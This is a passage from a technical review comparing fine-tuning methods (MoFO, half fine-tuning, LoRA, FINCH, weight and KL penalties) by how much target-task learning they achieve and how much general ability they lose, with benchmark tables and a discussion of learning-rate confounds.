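The table gives the target score, then the average on three general tests. Every row includes commonsense reasoning and HumanEval. The first row also includes MMLU, while the others include IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions.

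| Model and data | Starting model | Full fine-tuning | Half fine-tuning | LoRA | MoFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 13.7 / 43.9 | 49.4 / 38.3 | 47.5 / 43.8 | 43.3 / 43.1 | 47.7 / 44.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, maths | 13.7 / 43.8 | 48.4 / 36.4 | 46.9 / 38.4 | 45.3 / 40.2 | 47.1 / 40.9 |
| Gemma-2B-IT, maths | 11.4 / 40.9 | 42.0 / 32.3 | 41.5 / 33.1 | 40.6 / 36.8 | 42.1 / 37.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, medicine | 49.8 / 43.8 | 54.3 / 39.1 | 54.4 / 40.6 | 54.2 / 40.6 | 54.3 / 43.1 |

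On Llama-2-7B, MoFO achieved 95% of full fine-tuning's gain on the GSM8K word problems, and its average score for general ability didn't fall. LoRA achieved 83% of the gain and lost 0.8 points of general ability. Full fine-tuning lost 5.6 points, with the largest drop on HumanEval, from 24.2 to 16.1.

The medical experiment is the easiest to interpret, because all four methods ended within 0.2 points of one another on the target task. Full fine-tuning lost 4.7 points of general ability, LoRA and half fine-tuning each lost 3.2, and MoFO lost 0.7. The paper's text gives smaller losses for MoFO (0.2 points on average and 0.3 on IFEval), but its table shows IFEval falling by 2.8 points, from 41.4 to 38.6.

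MoFO reduced forgetting on the other two maths runs but did not prevent it. It lost 3.3 points on Gemma and 2.9 on the Llama chat model, compared with 8.6 and 7.4 for full fine-tuning. The chat model's figures may contain an error, since the paper reports the same starting scores for it as for the base model on both GSM8K (13.7) and commonsense reasoning (65.6).

### Half fine-tuning and the value of choosing by momentum

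Half fine-tuning trains a random half of the blocks in each transformer layer, freezes the rest, and then draws a new half. The selection doesn't depend on gradients or momentum.

On Llama-2-7B, this nearly matched MoFO. The 0.2-point difference on GSM8K is about three of the 1,319 test questions, and the sampling error of a score near 48% is about 1.4 points. MoFO's general average was 0.5 points higher, mostly because of a one-point lead on HumanEval (fewer than two of its 164 problems). These differences are too small to distinguish the two methods from a single run.

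Ranking weights by momentum, as MoFO does, allows a much smaller update fraction. When only 10% of the weights were updated, the model learned much less with random selection than with MoFO. But updating a random half of the weights is apparently enough for a good balance between learning and forgetting on this model.

MoFO's lead is clearer in the other three rows, where it retained 2.5 to 4.5 points more general ability than half fine-tuning at similar target scores. On the chat model, about 70% of the lead in both maths and medicine came from IFEval. Scores on this test depend on how a model writes as well as on what it can do. When Prashant and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors, its average IFEval answer shrank from 1,721 characters to 572, which probably made the model miss some instructions about length and format.

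The two methods also differ in both their selection rule and the fraction they update. Half fine-tuning updated 50% of the blocks at a time, while MoFO updated 15% of the weights on the Llama models and 5% on Gemma. Since MoFO retained less general ability when it updated more than 20% of the weights, some of its lead may come from the smaller fraction. Running both methods at several matched fractions would show how much the selection rule contributes.

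### Eight tasks in sequence

Chen and colleagues also trained TinyLlama-1.1B on the eight tasks of the TRACE benchmark, one after another. The tasks include coding, science questions, meeting summaries and German text simplification. Overall performance is the average score across the tasks at the end of the sequence. Backward transfer is the average change in a task's score from the end of its own training to the end of the sequence, so a negative value means later training lowered scores on earlier tasks, on average.

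| Method | Overall performance | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 38.4 | −10.3 |
| Half fine-tuning | 39.9 | −10.1 |
| MoFO | 41.3 | −5.4 |
| Gradient episodic memory | 40.8 | −8.5 |
| Gradient episodic memory with MoFO | 41.7 | −6.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 41.1 | −8.3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation with MoFO | 43.2 | −4.4 |
| Replay | 45.5 | +4.7 |
| Replay with MoFO | 47.0 | +4.8 |

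MoFO roughly halved the loss on earlier tasks, while half fine-tuning barely reduced it. Gradient episodic memory, which uses gradients from old tasks to adjust each update, did worse than MoFO alone on both forgetting and overall performance. Adding MoFO to it improved both scores but still led to more forgetting than MoFO alone.

Replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training data for the current one, did much better than any of these. Scores on the earlier tasks rose, since replay trains the model further on them. Adding MoFO raised overall performance by another 1.5 points but hardly changed backward transfer, so when combined with replay, MoFO seems to help with learning rather than retention.

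*Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), likewise rates replay as the most direct remedy for forgetting. Replay's drawbacks are storage and privacy, because it requires keeping the old data and having permission to reuse it. It is harder to use for preserving abilities from pre-training, since most developers don't release all their pre-training data. The TRACE result therefore shows what replay can do when the old examples are available. The single-task experiments on Llama and Gemma have no replay baseline, so they don't show whether replaying a small amount of public text would protect general abilities as well as MoFO does.

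### A lower learning rate as a rival explanation

MoFO may reduce forgetting mainly because it moves the weights less, which a lower learning rate would also do. With steady gradients, a random 15% mask would have the same effect as cutting the learning rate to 15% of its value, or from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $3\times10^{-6}$ in the Llama-2-7B experiment. The updates MoFO selects are larger than average, so its equivalent learning rate is probably between those two values.

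The obvious control is full fine-tuning at several learning rates in that range, but Chen and colleagues ran it only at $2\times10^{-5}$. Their Pareto fronts vary the update fraction, penalty strength and LoRA rank but keep the learning rate fixed, so they don't provide this control. No later study appears to have compared MoFO with full fine-tuning at a tuned learning rate.

Other work makes the rival explanation plausible. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025) reports that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the loss of general ability while keeping target performance comparable. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) tested whether this happens only because slower training learns less. They fine-tuned four one-billion-weight models on dialogue data at a range of learning rates and compared the runs at equal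 training loss. The models trained at higher rates still scored lower on six general tests.

To explain this, Rofin and colleagues moved the weights part of the way along each of the first 100 updates and measured the training loss and the change in the model's internal activations. The activations changed roughly in proportion to the distance moved, but the loss fell by less and less. Large steps therefore change the model more for the same improvement in loss. For example, a model with a single weight $\theta = 1$ and loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$ starts at a loss of 0.5. A step of 0.5 towards zero lowers the loss to 0.125. A step of 1.5 overshoots to −0.5 and reaches the same loss after moving three times as far.

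Most of the difference between learning rates appeared in the first steps of training, which suggests comparing MoFO with full fine-tuning that starts at a very low learning rate. If small early updates protect the model, full fine-tuning should then retain about as much as MoFO. If MoFO still retained more at the same target score, its choice of weights would explain part of the difference.

### FINCH and the cost of learning slowly

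A low learning rate can also leave the new task half learned. Prashant and colleagues address this with FINCH, the method that cuts the learning rate when the loss is high. It is based on a bound on how much one step of plain gradient descent can raise the loss on old tasks:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \le C_1\,\eta\,\sqrt{\mathcal{L}} + C_2\,\eta^2\,\mathcal{L}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the current batch, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The square root appears because the gradient depends on the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct ones, and that gap is at most $\sqrt{2\mathcal{L}}$. A lower loss therefore limits the size of the gradient, which limits how far the step can change the model's other predictions.

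FINCH keeps the first term constant by setting

$$\eta = \min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{\mathcal{L}}+\varepsilon}},\ \eta_{\max}\right)$$

where $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ is a running average of the loss and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the average loss is 4, the learning rate is half of $\eta_{\text{base}}$. If the loss falls to 0.25, the rate rises to twice $\eta_{\text{base}}$, unless it reaches the cap first.

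The experiments covered three tasks: the facts about invented authors, chemistry questions, and following instructions in Galician. The Galician score is how often a judge model preferred the tuned model's Galician to the starting model's, adjusted for ties. The table gives the target score, then the average change on four general benchmarks.

| Task and model | Starting target score | Full fine-tuning | Low learning rate | FINCH |
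|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors, Qwen3-4B | 53.5 | 83.5 / −9.6 | 65.8 / −1.5 | 83.3 / +0.1 |
| Authors, Llama-3-8B | 52.8 | 83.3 / −9.0 | 69.5 / −1.4 | 84.3 / −1.2 |
| Chemistry, Qwen3-4B | 29.2 | 62.5 / −10.9 | 56.7 / +0.6 | 65.0 / −1.6 |
| Chemistry, Llama-3-8B | 38.3 | 55.8 / −9.6 | 51.7 / −0.1 | 56.7 / +1.7 |
| Galician, Qwen3-4B | 50.0 | 89.0 / −14.3 | 77.5 / −0.7 | 90.0 / −2.4 |
| Galician, Llama-3-8B | 50.0 | 97.0 / −8.5 | 94.0 / −1.8 | 98.5 / −0.5 |

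For full fine-tuning, Prashant and colleagues searched six learning rates and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score on the target task. For the low-rate version, they used the highest rate at which the model lost less than two points of general ability on validation data. Summed over the six settings, the low rate removed 92% of the forgetting and FINCH removed 93%. But the low rate achieved only 41% of full fine-tuning's gain on the authors task with Qwen3-4B, compared with 94% on Galician with Llama-3-8B.

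A constant reduction in the learning rate would not necessarily reproduce MoFO's results. It might come close when fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on maths data, if learning to solve word problems is less demanding than memorising facts the model has never seen. FINCH is a stronger alternative because it updates all the weights and matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning in every setting. Its experiments did not include MoFO, BAdam or half fine-tuning.

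The theory behind FINCH doesn't fully explain these results, because the experiments used AdamW. Adam's steps don't shrink in proportion to the gradient, so a low loss doesn't guarantee a short step. FINCH may work mainly by starting slowly and speeding up later. The other methods warmed up over the first 5% of training and then lowered the learning rate, so a fixed schedule with a much longer warm-up would be a useful comparison.

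Adam can cancel much of the effect of gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.01 on Qwen3-4B barely changed the target score (83.5 to 81.8) or the average loss of general ability (9.6 to 8.3), as expected if Adam cancelled most of the shrinkage. At a threshold of 0.0001, the target score dropped to 58.5 and the loss of general ability to 4.6. A gradient of that length spread over four billion weights is typically about $1.6\times10^{-9}$ per weight. This is below Adam's usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, so Adam no longer cancels the shrinkage and its steps become much shorter.

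FINCH also shows why broad tests matter. After training with it on the authors task, Qwen3-4B's general average was unchanged, but its stated confidence became less accurate. Its Brier score, which measures this error, rose by 9.1 points, compared with 14.7 under full fine-tuning.

### LoRA with a tuned learning rate

LoRA is reputed to learn less and forget less than full fine-tuning, and the MoFO results for Llama-2-7B show the same pattern. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) attribute this pattern to comparing the methods at a single learning rate each. They could reproduce it by keeping only the rate at which each method learned best. Full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less if it uses a lower rate.

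In the main experiment, they pre-trained GPT-2-small and then fine-tuned it on maths, instructions or code. For each method, they searched a grid of learning rates, saved checkpoints during training, and measured forgetting by the loss on pre-training text. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Higher LoRA ranks generally gave a better trade-off, the opposite of what one would expect if training fewer parameters protected the model from forgetting.

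Full fine-tuning with AdamW also had the better front when Llama-2-7B was trained on MetaMathQA, the source of Chen and colleagues' maths examples. MoFO's lead over LoRA on this model is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, because well-tuned full fine-tuning might beat LoRA too. Adding MoFO to this experiment would most directly test the learning-rate explanation.

How much a model learns and forgets depends partly on whether fine-tuning uses the same optimiser as pre-training. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which was pre-trained with AdamW, on maths. Full fine-tuning with Muon led to less learning and more forgetting than with Adam, and LoRA reduced the forgetting under Muon. Restricting the update may therefore help most when the fine-tuning optimiser differs from the one used in pre-training.

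In the FINCH experiments, LoRA lost less general ability than full fine-tuning, with losses totaling 36.4 points over the six settings compared with 61.9. But it scored lower on chemistry with Qwen3-4B, at 51.7 compared with 62.5. Prashant and colleagues tried only LoRA learning rates of $2\times10^{-4}$ and above, so LoRA might have forgotten less at a lower rate. They also chose its checkpoints by target score, without considering retention.

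MoFO can be combined with LoRA by using its filter to choose which of LoRA's trainable parameters to update. On Llama-2-7B, Chen and colleagues found that adding MoFO to LoRA barely changed the GSM8K score (from 43.3 to 43.4) but raised the average score on general benchmarks from 43.1 to 43.9, mostly because of a gain on MMLU.

### Penalties on weights and on outputs

Chen and colleagues compared MoFO with penalties on distance from the starting weights, which should be strong alternatives if that distance causes forgetting. They tried five strengths of a squared penalty and four of a penalty on absolute changes. MoFO had the better Pareto front, with larger target-task gains at a similar level of forgetting. They tested the penalties only at MoFO's learning rate, so the experiment doesn't show how well the penalties would work at other rates.

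The FINCH study has the reverse limitation, since it searched learning rates but tested the squared penalty at only one strength. The penalty reduced forgetting on the authors task by 4.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.6 for Llama-3-8B. It had little effect on chemistry for either model or on Galician for Llama-3-8B, and it increased forgetting on Galician for Qwen3-4B from 14.3 to 18.6 points. Total forgetting over all six settings fell by only 4%, from 61.9 to 59.4 points.

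The penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$ pulls each weight back in proportion to how far it has moved, so the pull is zero at the start and Adam's first step is as long as it would be without the penalty. The same is true of a penalty on KL divergence, because the KL is at its minimum when the model hasn't changed. If the first steps do most of the damage, as Rofin and colleagues' results suggest, both penalties act too late. A mask or a lower learning rate shortens even the first steps.

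WiSE-FT, another method in the FINCH study, directly halves the weight distance by averaging the starting and fine-tuned weights. Yet its models lost 75.6 points of general ability over the six settings, more than the 61.9 lost under full fine-tuning. The search for the best target score may have led to a higher learning rate for WiSE-FT, which could have moved the weights farther before averaging. Even so, halving the distance after fine-tuning doesn't guarantee less forgetting.

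In GPT-2 experiments by Liu and colleagues, plain SGD forgot much more than Adam at the same level of learning. This result is also hard to reconcile with the distance explanation, because in simple linear problems gradient descent reaches the solution nearest its starting point. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to pre-training with Adam, which they say shapes the model so that Adam's later updates do less harm. If so, forgetting depends on an update's direction as well as its length.

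In some experiments, KL predicts forgetting better than weight distance does, but KL penalties did not reliably protect old abilities when Chavan et al. and Padmanabhan et al. tried them. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compared optimisers on models with 1.2 billion weights and on Qwen3 models, over a range of learning rates, and concluded that forward KL is more informative about forgetting than the learning rate or the size of the weight change. For all four starting models, the optimiser that produced the lower KL at its chosen learning rate also retained more ability on six general tasks. For Qwen3, however, KL was less clearly related to the rise in loss on general text.

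These studies used different models and data, so they don't show which penalty is better. The weight penalty has reduced forgetting in some settings and needs only a stored copy of the starting weights. A KL penalty also requires running the starting model on the training examples, which adds computation.

### Tests on newer models

Almost all the evidence for MoFO comes from its developers and from models released in 2024 or earlier, and there appears to be no independent test on a model from 2025 or later. Other researchers have used BAdam as a baseline, notably in the MISA experiments, but those experiments used Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models and mostly measured target-task scores. They don't show whether BAdam causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning at a tuned learning rate.

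Results on older models may not carry over to newer ones, because models trained on more text can be more fragile. In this effect, known as catastrophic overtraining, longer pre-training improves the starting model but makes the fine-tuned one worse. Rofin and colleagues attribute it to the way developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, which leaves the model in a region where the loss curves more sharply. Fine-tuning at a given learning rate then causes more forgetting. Shorter steps, whether from a mask or a lower learning rate, may therefore protect newer models more than they protected Llama-2-7B.
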